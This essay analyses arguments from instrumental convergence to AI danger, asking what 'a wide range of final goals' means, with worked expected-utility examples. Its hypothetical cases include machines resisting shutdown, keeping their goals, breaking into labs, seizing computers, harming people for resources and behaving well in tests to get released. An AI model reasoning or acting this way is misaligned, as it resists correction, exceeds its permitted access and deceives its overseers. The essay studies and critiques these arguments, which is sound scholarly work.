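# What "a wide range of final goals" must mean in arguments from instrumental convergence to AI danger

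## The instrumental convergence thesis and the argument built on it

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain aims, including staying in existence, gathering resources and keeping one's present goals, are useful means to a wide range of final goals. Many intelligent agents, human or artificial, will therefore pursue these aims even if their final goals differ. Philosophers and computer scientists use the thesis to argue that advanced AI is dangerous even if nobody knows what a given system ultimately wants. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes the thesis as foundational to work on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend them to have. How much the argument proves depends on what "a wide range" means.

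A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it values because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, a student may value wages because they pay for music lessons. An aim that serves many different final goals is a convergent aim.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Although this goal doesn't mention people or power, the machine has a reason to survive, because it can't compute more digits if its operators switch it off. It also has a reason to keep its final goal from being altered, which is called goal integrity. If the operators planned to make it count grains of sand instead, the machine would judge that change by its current goal, and a future spent counting sand would be almost worthless by that standard. Finally, it has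 a reason to acquire resources, because more processors and electricity would let it compute more digits, and since the decimals of pi never end, no amount of hardware would be enough.

A goal with a natural stopping point does not necessarily change this. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck the count, as long as the checks don't use up anything it values more.

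Bostrom allows exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that a partner who can inspect its goals will trust its promises. An agent without efficient technology may use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler go further and argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

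This is why the official version of the thesis doesn't cover every goal. Bostrom defines an aim as convergent if attaining it would raise the chances that the agent's goal comes about "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such an aim. Raising the chances of a goal is only one of several ways to define being useful for it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that any argument of this kind needs some account of what it is to promote a goal.

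Bostrom credits the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with the pioneering work. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. To keep playing, it resists anyone who tries to unplug it, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. Bostrom keeps the idea but drops the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that people file tax returns because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

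### The argument for danger

The digits-of-pi machine bears humans no malice, but they might switch it off, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom warns that it will turn against them if it expects more digits from a world without people. He later suggested, in a 2014 book, that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, is the "default outcome" of creating a machine superintelligence. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedges most of these claims and never explicitly formulates a careful argument for that conclusion. Such an argument would go roughly as follows.

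1. The aim (survival, say, or resources) is useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Agents with such goals will pursue the aim.
3. The AI that people build will probably have such a goal.
4. It will pursue the aim far enough to do great harm.
5. So danger is probable.

Critics have attacked nearly every step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition already contains the inference from what would be useful (step 1) to what agents will do (step 2), and that this inference needs a separate defence. He also distinguishes pursuing an aim from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree, which is the subject of step 4. Most people seek money, for example, but few would rob a bank for it, and fewer still want permanent control over humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,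 describes several ways a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might nonetheless end in catastrophe. Its success might leave humanity powerless, which could itself count as a catastrophe. The agent might use its power to realise a final goal that is terrible for people, or the best means to power might include wiping people out.

The phrase "a wide range" enters at step 1, and step 2 retains it in the words "such goals", but it matters most at step 3. In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad reconstructs the argument with survival as the aim. His version starts from the premise that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself. It concludes that, for a wide range of final goals and situations, agents with those goals are likely to avoid shutdown. "Likely" here describes what an agent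 does once it has such a goal, and leaves open how likely any system is to have one. Step 3 has to connect the argument to actual machines, and it can do so only if the width of the range bears on that second probability.

An argument for AI danger can avoid step 3 and still depend on instrumental convergence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives an argument with six premises. By 2070, he proposes, it will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that act on plans of their own, and there will be strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity, and that will be an existential catastrophe. Step 3 relies on a claim about the range of possible goals, whereas the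 alignment premise is a claim about engineering, and Carlsmith needs only some systems, out of perhaps very many, to seek power. Instrumental convergence is used to defend these premises. As Thorstad reads the literature, the power-seeking premise is defended by saying that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and the alignment premise by saying that useful goals for which power has no value are hard to find.

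Tarsney sets out a more cautious version of the argument. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and if training cannot be relied on to remove that tendency, then nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new system lacks it. That is enough to call building such a system risky, but it is a much weaker claim than that harm is more likely than not. From here on, "probable danger" means that harm is more likely than not.

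### Goals as points in a space

Describing how wide a range of goals is requires a way to represent goals. This is usually a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the more the agent wants that outcome. For example, the pi machine might face three possible outcomes. In the first, it converts most of the planet into hardware and computes an enormous number of digits. In the second, it runs on one rack in a laboratory and computes a modest number, while people live as before. In the third, its operators switch it off, and people live as before. The machine's goal might then be represented by the list (1, 0.4, 0), which gives the utility of each outcome in order.

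The 0.4 means that this agent would be indifferent between the laboratory for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the planet-sized computer and a 60% chance of shutdown. The numbers represent only such comparisons, so the list (10, 4, 0) describes the same agent on a different scale.

A situation is a choice between acts with known probabilities. In this one, the machine's operators are about to switch it off. If it complies, the third outcome is certain. If it resists, the three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. Resisting scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5, and complying scores 0, so the machine resists. An agent that cares most about its operators getting their way might have the utilities (0, 0.3, 1). For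 that agent, resisting scores 0.35 and complying scores 1, so it lets them switch it off. Both agents can be equally intelligent and hold the same beliefs.

A list of this kind can also represent a mixture of concerns. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios picture an agent as a single-minded optimiser with one overriding goal, and this answers part of that objection. An agent that likes digits but wants people left alone might have the list (0, 1, 0.8). It then complies, because complying scores 0.8 and resisting scores 0.66. If the last number is 0.5 instead, it resists, because resisting scores 0.6 and complying scores 0.5. Whether the agent resists therefore depends on the weights, and step 1 has to hold for whole lists. Thorstad similarly argues that showing that survival serves one of an agent's goals does not show that it serves all of them together.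 Representing goals this way does assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney makes that assumption and calls it substantive, though he adds that it concerns how the agent reasons and leaves the content of its goals open.

Goal space is the set of all final goals under consideration. With three outcomes, it is the set of all lists of three utilities. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, these lists fill a cube in which each point is a goal. With *n* outcomes, the cube has *n* dimensions. In the shutdown example, if the list is (*u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃), resisting beats complying exactly when 0.3*u*₁ + 0.5*u*₂ is greater than 0.8*u*₃. The goals that satisfy this inequality favour survival over the alternative in this situation, and they form a region of the cube called the favouring set. Step 1 amounts to the claim that regions like this one are wide.

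A probability distribution over goals assigns each region of the cube the probability that the agent's goal lies there. The goals that rank the planet-sized computer first fill a third of the cube by volume, so a distribution that spreads probability evenly gives them a probability of one third. If instead developers succeed nine times in ten in building a machine that ranks the laboratory first, those same goals have a probability of at most one tenth. Knowing which goals favour an aim is therefore not enough to determine how likely a machine is to have one of them.

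To conclude that danger is probable, we need a fairly high probability, *p*, that the system's goal favours the instrumental aim. Let *q* be the probability that a system with such a goal pursues the aim to the point of great harm. The probability of harm by this route is then *p* × *q*. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.8, this is 0.48, which is alarming but still less than even. If *p* is below one half, the product is also below one half, whatever the value of *q*.

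Arguments for danger usually pair the instrumental convergence thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. The orthogonality thesis implies that a great many final goals are possible for a superintelligence, but it doesn't imply anything about how likely each one is.

The probabilities must come from another source. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, a superintelligence's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. But he thinks it is fair to worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the many other things it might have wanted.

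"A wide range of final goals" can describe the favouring set in at least three ways. On the generic reading, the set is open and dense. Open means that any small enough change to a goal in the set leaves it in the set, and dense means that every possible goal has goals from the set arbitrarily close to it. On the positive-measure reading, the set has a share of goal space greater than zero, however small, under a stated measure. On the typicality reading, the set contains more than half of all goals, or nearly all, under a stated probability distribution.

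## What the authors' own wording says about how many goals

Bostrom's 2012 paper varies its wording from page to page on how many goals favour an aim, and it uses no open sets or probability measures. Just before the definition, Bostrom writes that some objectives are useful for "almost any final goal", and that "almost any intelligent agent" is therefore likely to pursue them. He then presents the definition as a formulation of this thesis, but the wording there is "a wide range" of goals and "many" agents.

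"Almost any" and "many" are different claims, because only "almost any" means that exceptions are rare. Many people are left-handed, for example, although about nine in ten are not. The definition could therefore be true even if most goals fell outside the range.

Bostrom's wording changes again when he turns to particular aims. He writes that an agent that doesn't value its survival for its own sake would still care about it "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions". The range here is of conditions, not goals, and his argument starts with an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. He claims that "an extremely wide range" of possible goals would lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, but here he is discussing a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Even a singleton that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to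 build defences for the planet, and computers to work out how best to use the planet. An agent that has rivals and starts late may find that they have already taken everything within reach. His strongest phrase about goals therefore applies to a narrow class of situations.

The definition uses the word "implying" to move from a claim about goals to a claim about agents. Gallow and Thorstad object that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. To make this move, we also need to know how agents are spread over the goals. Suppose there are 100 possible goals and survival serves 90 of them. Ten companies each build a machine, and because they copy one another's methods, all ten machines end up with the same goal, which is one that survival doesn't serve. None of the machines then has a reason to pursue survival, even though it serves 90% of the possible goals.

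In his 2014 book, as Gallow quotes it, Bostrom replaced "many intelligent agents" with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". The new phrase describes how varied the agents are but still doesn't indicate what share of intelligent agents they make up.

### Defaults and single examples

Omohundro describes his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a claim about what happens if nobody intervenes, so it could be true of every system even if people successfully counteracted the drives in all of them. To estimate what share of systems would have the drives, we would need to know how often people try to counteract them and how often they succeed.

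The chess robot shows what counteracting the drives involves. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says the robot will become a killer if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. He expects the drives to have a quite negative effect overall unless designers add "prosocial terms" to the utility function. A robot with such a term has a different final goal, and the default claim leaves open whether such goals are rare or common in goal space.

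Omohundro also makes some claims about the proportion of goals. In 2013 he writes that "most goals" require physical and computational resources, and in his 2008 talk he says that more space, time, matter and energy would help with "almost all goals". He doesn't count the goals in either place.

One exception Omohundro gives to goal integrity is a machine whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. This machine does best by overwriting the stored function. Omohundro sets the case aside as very obscure and "probably not the sort of system we want to design". That is a good reason to expect few such machines, but it depends on what people want to build and doesn't show that such goals are a small share of all possible goals.

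*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) quotes a shorter example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A robot sent for coffee has a reason to stay in operation even if nobody gave it a wish to live. The example is persuasive because the reasoning doesn't depend on coffee, and would work equally well for posting a letter or any other task the robot has to be around to finish. It supports the claim that survival serves any goal of this kind, but one example can't establish what share of goals are of this kind.

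Ngo and colleagues add that survival is useful to this robot only until it has fetched the coffee. They therefore focus on "broadly-scoped" goals, such as those that apply over long periods or at large scales. They argue separately that training is likely to produce such goals, so their argument doesn't need a claim about all possible goals.

### The later formulas

Ngo and colleagues describe the thesis in two ways within one section. They write "many goals" in the heading, but in the opening sentence they credit Bostrom with the claim that some subgoals are useful for "almost any final goal".

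Thorstad collects several other versions. Adam Bales and colleagues write of "a wide variety of final goals". Leonard Dung keeps Bostrom's "wide range" for both goals and situations. In another paper, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales attribute to Bostrom a formulation with "almost any final goal", which is closer to the sentence before Bostrom's definition than to the definition itself. Carlsmith's premise, by contrast, is only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power.

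Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make one of the strongest claims. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which supplements their 2025 book, they write that dangerous strategies are useful for "the vast majority of possible terminal goals", where "terminal" means final. They also write "almost any goal", and explain that they include "almost" because an AI that deeply cares about humans is not impossible. That explanation doesn't indicate how rare the exceptions are.

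Yudkowsky and Soares compare convergent aims to refuelling, because almost all drivers need to stop for fuel sometimes, whatever their destination. We believe this because we know what cars people own and how far they drive. A list of every possible destination wouldn't establish it. For AI, the equivalent would be knowing which goals machines actually end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares claim separately that current methods can produce an enormously wide variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape.

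The table gives the nearest reading of each phrase. "Variety" here means many different kinds of goal.

| Phrase | Who uses it | Nearest reading |
|---|---|---|
| "a wide range" of final goals | Bostrom in the definition; Dung | Variety |
| "an extremely wide range" of goals | Bostrom, on unlimited resources for a singleton | Variety, perhaps typicality |
| "a fairly wide range of conditions" | Bostrom, on survival | Variety of situations |
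| "a wide variety of final goals" | Bales and colleagues | Variety |
| "almost any final goal" | Bostrom before the definition; Ngo and colleagues | Typicality (nearly all) |
| "the vast majority" of possible goals | If Anyone Builds It | Typicality (nearly all) |
| "most goals" | Omohundro; If Anyone Builds It | Typicality (more than half) |
| "unless explicitly counteracted" | Omohundro | A default, with no share |
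| "some" misaligned systems | Carlsmith | A number of systems, with no share of goals |

Summaries of this literature sometimes drop the qualification. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that a few goals are instrumental to "almost all possible final goals", then concludes that all advanced AIs will pursue them. A commentary on Bostrom's book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says that anything likely to help an agent in many environments, whatever its final goals, is likely to be a sub-goal "of all agents".

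### Range as variety

In everyday English, "a wide range" usually means variety. Aspirin is useful for a wide range of complaints, including headaches, fevers and sore joints, even though there are thousands of diseases and it does nothing for most of them. It may still help a large share of patients, because headaches are so common. We can't infer either the share of diseases or the share of patients it helps from the number of different complaints it treats.

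How varied a set of goals is does not determine what proportion of all possible goals it contains. Suppose survival serves goals of many kinds, including some about mathematics, art, animals and stars, but only 1% of the goals of each kind. The goals it serves are then varied, but they are a small share of all possible goals. Now suppose that nearly all possible goals are to count up to some particular number, and that survival serves all of these goals and no others. The goals it serves then include nearly every possible goal, but they are all of one kind.

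The variety reading fits the examples well. Bostrom's machines calculate pi, make paperclips and count the grains of sand on Boracay, and he chose these goals because they are so unlike human goals. Omohundro writes that subgoals about resources appear in "a wide variety of systems", and Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes "a widely different range" of goals leading to very similar strategies. IEET compares convergent aims to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in nearly all environments, and lineages with very different histories have evolved it repeatedly. Biologists can recognise a good trick from those separate histories without calculating the fraction of all possible environments in which it would be useful.

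The generic reading fits the wording poorly by comparison. Whether a set of goals is open and dense depends on how close goals are to one another, and none of the phrases in the table is about closeness. Yudkowsky and Soares come nearest when they write that the outlook is "relatively insensitive to the details" of an AI's goal. This resembles openness, since a small change of goal would leave the danger in place, but they don't claim that dangerous goals lie close to every possible goal, as density requires. Their remark is also about machines that don't care about people at all, which already excludes part of goal space.

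The positive-measure reading is too weak because it would count any share of goals greater than zero, even one in a billion, as a wide range.

Typicality is harder to dismiss, because it is the natural reading of "most", "almost any" and "the vast majority", and it also suits Bostrom's purpose in introducing the thesis. He lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And if we know "virtually nothing" about its final goals, we may still be able to predict some of its behaviour from convergent instrumental reasons.

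Variety is the best reading of Bostrom's definition, but this third kind of prediction, that the aim is probable for an unknown goal, also requires typicality. If a stranger has an unknown illness, knowing that aspirin treats many different complaints doesn't tell us whether it will probably help. We also need to know how common those complaints are among people like the stranger.

### From a caution to a default outcome

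Bostrom concludes at the end of his 2012 paper that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate pi, make paperclips or count sand would leave human interests alone. This conclusion requires only a weak reading of "a wide range". Even if most goals were harmless, we could not blithely assume safety if a machine might really have one goal that would give it a reason to do harm in some situation it might really face.

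Bostrom goes further in his 2014 book. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that discusses the book chapter by chapter, quotes the central sentence, in which he writes that the first superintelligence "may" be able to shape the future of life from Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without limit. Bostrom adds that people depend on many local resources to survive. The blog concludes that such a machine might have both the means and the motive to act in ways that wipe humanity out.

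"Would likely" is a claim about one machine whose goals nobody yet knows. For that claim to follow from instrumental convergence, the goals that favour the predicted behaviour must be varied, and the machine must also be likely to have one of them.

Bostrom states his conclusion cautiously. In the sentence Gallow quotes, Bostrom does not claim that catastrophe is probable, only that we can begin to see "the outlines of an argument for fearing" that existential catastrophe is the default outcome. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the thesis as a claim about a "plausible" default outcome. Gallow contrasts Bostrom's sentence with Yudkowsky's 2023 claim that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies.

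Bostrom argues that behaving nicely in pre-release tests is a convergent aim for friendly and unfriendly machines alike, because both will want their developers to release them. If he is right, passing a test is no evidence that a machine is friendly. Suppose the probability that a machine is unfriendly is 0.6 before the test. If both kinds always pass, it is still 0.6 afterwards. If friendly machines always pass but unfriendly ones pass only half the time, it falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or about 0.43. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that, taken seriously, Bostrom's argument seems to mean that no amount of testing could ever rule out a dangerous machine. His argument also means that testing can't make up for ignorance about how common dangerous goals were to begin with, so the conclusion depends heavily on that first estimate.

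"Default outcome" could mean the most likely outcome or, as Omohundro uses "default", the outcome if nobody prevents it. In Omohundro's sense, the favouring goals need to be typical only among machines that nobody has successfully steered towards a safe goal. Suppose that developers make half of all machines safe by steering them, and that 90% of the rest would cause a catastrophe. Catastrophe is then the default in Omohundro's sense, but the probability that any given machine would cause one is 45%.

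## Which goals count as favouring survival, resources and goal integrity

To estimate what share of goals favours an aim, we first have to decide what counts as favouring it. Suppose a machine wants only to prove a certain theorem, and its present computer gives it an 80% chance of success. A second computer would be useful, because it would raise that chance to 90%. But to get one, the machine would have to break into a neighbouring laboratory, with a 25% chance that its operators would notice and switch it off before it proved anything. Breaking in would therefore give it a 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% chance of a proof, so it does better to keep using only its present computer. If the risk of detection were only 5%, breaking in would give it an 85.5% chance, and it would go ahead.

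Now suppose the machine could instead try to seize all the computers in the world, which would ruin the people who depend on them. The attempt has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, the machine has a 99% chance of getting a proof, and if it fails, the operators switch the machine off. The overall chance of a proof is 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%, so a machine that cares only about the proof prefers this plan to a single break-in. A machine that also minds ruining people, even one twentieth as much as it wants the proof, scores the plan at 0.891 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.846, so it chooses the single break-in, which scores 0.855.

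### Three sets of goals

Both machines would find a second computer useful, and both would break in to get one if the risk were low, but only one would ruin people to get more. We can therefore ask how many goals an aim is useful for, how many make it rational to pursue the aim given the drawbacks and risks, and how many make it rational to pursue the aim to catastrophic lengths. These questions pick out three different sets of goals. The favouring set defined earlier is of the second kind, because its definition compares acts and includes their chances of failure.

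Gallow distinguishes between what is valuable to have and what is rational to pursue. His "convergent instrumental value thesis" holds that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be valuable for a superintelligence to have. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that it would probably be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. An argument for danger must include a prediction of what the superintelligence will do, so it needs the second thesis. Gallow warns that people blur the two theses when they write that a machine "will be incentivised" to get something.

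Thorstad names the claim about each set. Goal Realization is the claim about usefulness. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue what is useful in this way. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Gallow's billionaire example is about effort and risk. Thorstad's example removes the risk. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

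Evidence that an aim is useful for many goals is therefore only weak evidence that agents with those goals would cause a catastrophe. Suppose resources would be useful for 90 out of 100 goals. Depending on the situation, it could be rational to go and get them for all 90 of those goals, for 40 or for none, and the number of goals that make it rational to take them from all of humanity could be lower still. Whether an agent would pursue resources depends on what it would have to give up or risk to get them, and whether that pursuit would lead to catastrophe depends on what else the agent values and how much more it stands to gain.

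People have suggested to Gallow that pursuing useful things would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for us, so it would pursue most of what is useful to it. He replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right about only some downsides, since a more skilful burglar is less likely to get caught, whatever the burglar wants. In the example above, skill could cut the risk of detection from 25% to 5%, but it couldn't change how much the machine minds ruining people.

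Thorstad describes two kinds of goal that could lead to catastrophe. An agent might give far too little weight to disempowering humans, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might give that some weight but value its other aims so highly that achievable success outweighs the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping". Whether a given weight is enough depends on how much the agent could gain, as the theorem machine shows. Seizing the world's computers improves on a single break-in by only 3.6 percentage points, so a weight of 0.05 on ruining people is enough to stop it. If the machine's goal were to produce as many proofs as possible, and the world's computers would bring it a million times as many, the same weight would not stop it. Thorstad points out that misalignment can also be trivial. An AI that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea has an undesirable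 goal, but nobody needs to fear it.

Definitions of convergence differ over which set of goals they describe. Bostrom's begins with whether a strategy is useful. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* instead calls a strategy convergent if the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to use it. This definition concerns whether an agent would pursue the strategy, since a best policy already takes costs into account. It also covers fewer goals, because it leaves out those that need long descriptions.

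### Survival

The informal argument for survival, illustrated by the pi machine, covers goals that an agent can advance further if it still exists later. Some goals fall outside it because the agent achieves them by ceasing to exist. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is suicide and which can kill itself immediately. Other goals, like the coffee robot's, are soon complete.

A third group of exceptions involves goals that another agent can carry out. If the operators of the pi machine plan to replace it with a faster machine that also calculates pi, letting them do so serves its goal. Bostrom's exception for programs that can copy themselves is similar. For such agents, he suggests, goal integrity may matter more than the survival of any particular program or machine.

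Even the suicidal agent doesn't favour ending itself in every situation. If its operators have a backup and would restart it, the agent has a reason to keep running until it has deleted the backup. So we can't tell which goals are exceptions without describing the choice the agent faces.

### Goal integrity

The argument for goal integrity is that an agent will do more for its present goals if it keeps them. This applies only to final goals, because any sensible agent drops a subgoal when it learns of a better route to its final goal.

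Bostrom lists three exceptions to goal integrity besides the agent that changes its goals so that others will trust its promises. An agent may change its goals to please or thwart people who care what those goals are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And it may do better to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

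Gallow adds a case with two buttons. The agent wants only to press the left button as many times as possible, but pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button as many times as possible. Pressing the right button reverses the change. The agent therefore best serves its current goal by repeatedly giving it up. Few people would build such an agent, but the example shows that wanting something to happen in the future doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to keep wanting it.

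In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler make a more general objection. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments from instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality. But they argue that giving up a goal never violates means-rationality, because by the time the agent fails to take a means the goal requires, it no longer has that goal.

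A critic on LessWrong, an online forum, simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall half finished. By then she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't neglecting anything she wants.

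A natural objection is that Marian is already irrational about means on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one unless she presses the button. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this "delay objection". They answer that means-rationality doesn't prohibit an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails. The critic responds that an agent is irrational about means if it neglects a necessary means to something it wants now, even if it hasn't yet failed at anything, and that on the first day pressing the button is such a means.

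Much of this dispute depends on which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today and 10 tomorrow, or make 10 paperclips today, switch tonight to wanting cakes, and bake 10 cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, both plans are worth 20. Another commenter notes that an agent of the second kind would do even better by giving itself a very easy goal. The expected-utility maximisers described earlier use one list of utilities for every outcome, including outcomes in which they have changed, so they have a reason to press Marian's button. The timing argument gives a reason to doubt that rationality requires an agent to judge its future this way, but it doesn't affect the calculation for agents that do.

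In the LessWrong discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that giving it up isn't irrational. So goal integrity remains useful for a great many goals, and his objection is to inferring from this what rational agents will do. He also finds it plausible that people will build AI systems that protect their values, partly because humans do so themselves. He points out that this argument is narrower, because it rests on assumptions about the systems people are likely to build. Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would apply even to a mind unlike any we know.

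### Resources

Matter and energy can be turned into almost anything, and an agent can often trade what it can't use, so resources can serve many different goals. Against the stronger claim that more resources are better for almost any goal, Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no need to hoard resources or take apart your body for its atoms, and doing either would delay the milk.

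Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has a use for endless resources if it loses nothing by rechecking its count. The milk agent looks similar, but it does lose something by taking extra time, because its goal includes speed. After it has delivered the milk, though, Bostrom's argument might apply to it too. There is a tiny chance that it went to the wrong house, and it could use more resources to make sure if it loses nothing by doing so.

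If the paperclip agent is already 99.9% sure of its count, more checking would add at most 0.001 to its expected utility. Even a slight aversion to harming people could outweigh that gain. Bostrom's reply therefore shows that a modest goal can lead an agent to seek unlimited resources, but only if the agent cares about almost nothing else that seeking them would damage.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give the argument a mathematical form. Their universe consists of separate regions. The agent's actions in each region can use up resources or produce new ones, which it can then spend in other regions. The value it gives to a final state of the universe is the sum of the values it gives to the state of each region, *U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ. It follows whichever plan leads to the highest total.

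They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and eventually replaces any it uses up, as when a solar panel generates more energy than went into making it. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, meaning that it values every state of the region equally. If the agent has enough resources to carry out a cheap lunch there alongside an optimal plan for the rest, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes some. This still holds for an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

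In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may weight some regions more heavily than others.

Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 11, and the only other region is 00. The agent values each 1 in the other region at 1. If it leaves the people's bits alone, it can score at most 1 in the other region, by burning one 0 to flip the other. If it burns both of the people's bits, it can flip both 0s and score 2. An agent that is indifferent to the people's region therefore burns it. If the agent values each 1 in the people's region at *w*, leaving that region alone scores 1 + 2*w* and burning it scores 2, so the agent burns it whenever *w* is less than one half.

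A high value of *w* protects people in this case only because their region is already in the state the agent prefers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent that gives a region any positive weight will leave at most one 0 in it. People who wanted to keep their 0s would lose nearly all of them, because the agent would either burn them for energy or change them into something it values more.

They use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful machine would leave us alone because space has so much more energy. As long as taking the Earth's resources yields more than it uses up, a machine that doesn't care about the Earth has a reason to take them as well as those in space. They also predict that such a machine would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

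The theorems apply to one utility function at a time and don't establish how many utility functions meet their conditions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources that return at least as much as it takes to obtain them. The post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDPs are Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice) interprets their paper as suggesting that, under an assumption about utility functions, the vast majority of them give an agent an incentive to control much of the future. In the small example, "most" would be true if *w* were usually below one half, and checking that would require a probability distribution over goals.

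The theorems also don't show that the agent would cause a catastrophe. An agent counts as taking resources from a region if it performs even one action there that produces some, such as installing a solar panel. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips whole regions because burning a bit carries no risk and there are always more 0s to flip. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is an idealised, more or less omniscient maximiser. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation only crudely.

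### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom's definition requires that attaining an aim "increase the chances" that an agent achieves its goal. Sharadin objects that the definition is incomplete until we know what to compare those chances with.

One possible baseline is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing could then never count as favouring a goal, even when it is the best way to achieve it. Another baseline is the chance of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests this with an academic called Artie, who wants tenure. Artie has an 88% chance of choosing to publish regularly, a 10% chance of publishing sporadically and a 2% chance of never publishing. The chances of tenure are 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, so before Artie decides, the overall chance is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower this to 75%, so by this standard it works against tenure,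 even though it gives Artie a far better chance than never publishing.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. This makes it easy to construct claims that sound frightening but are harmless. For example, Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if you expect him to face that choice.

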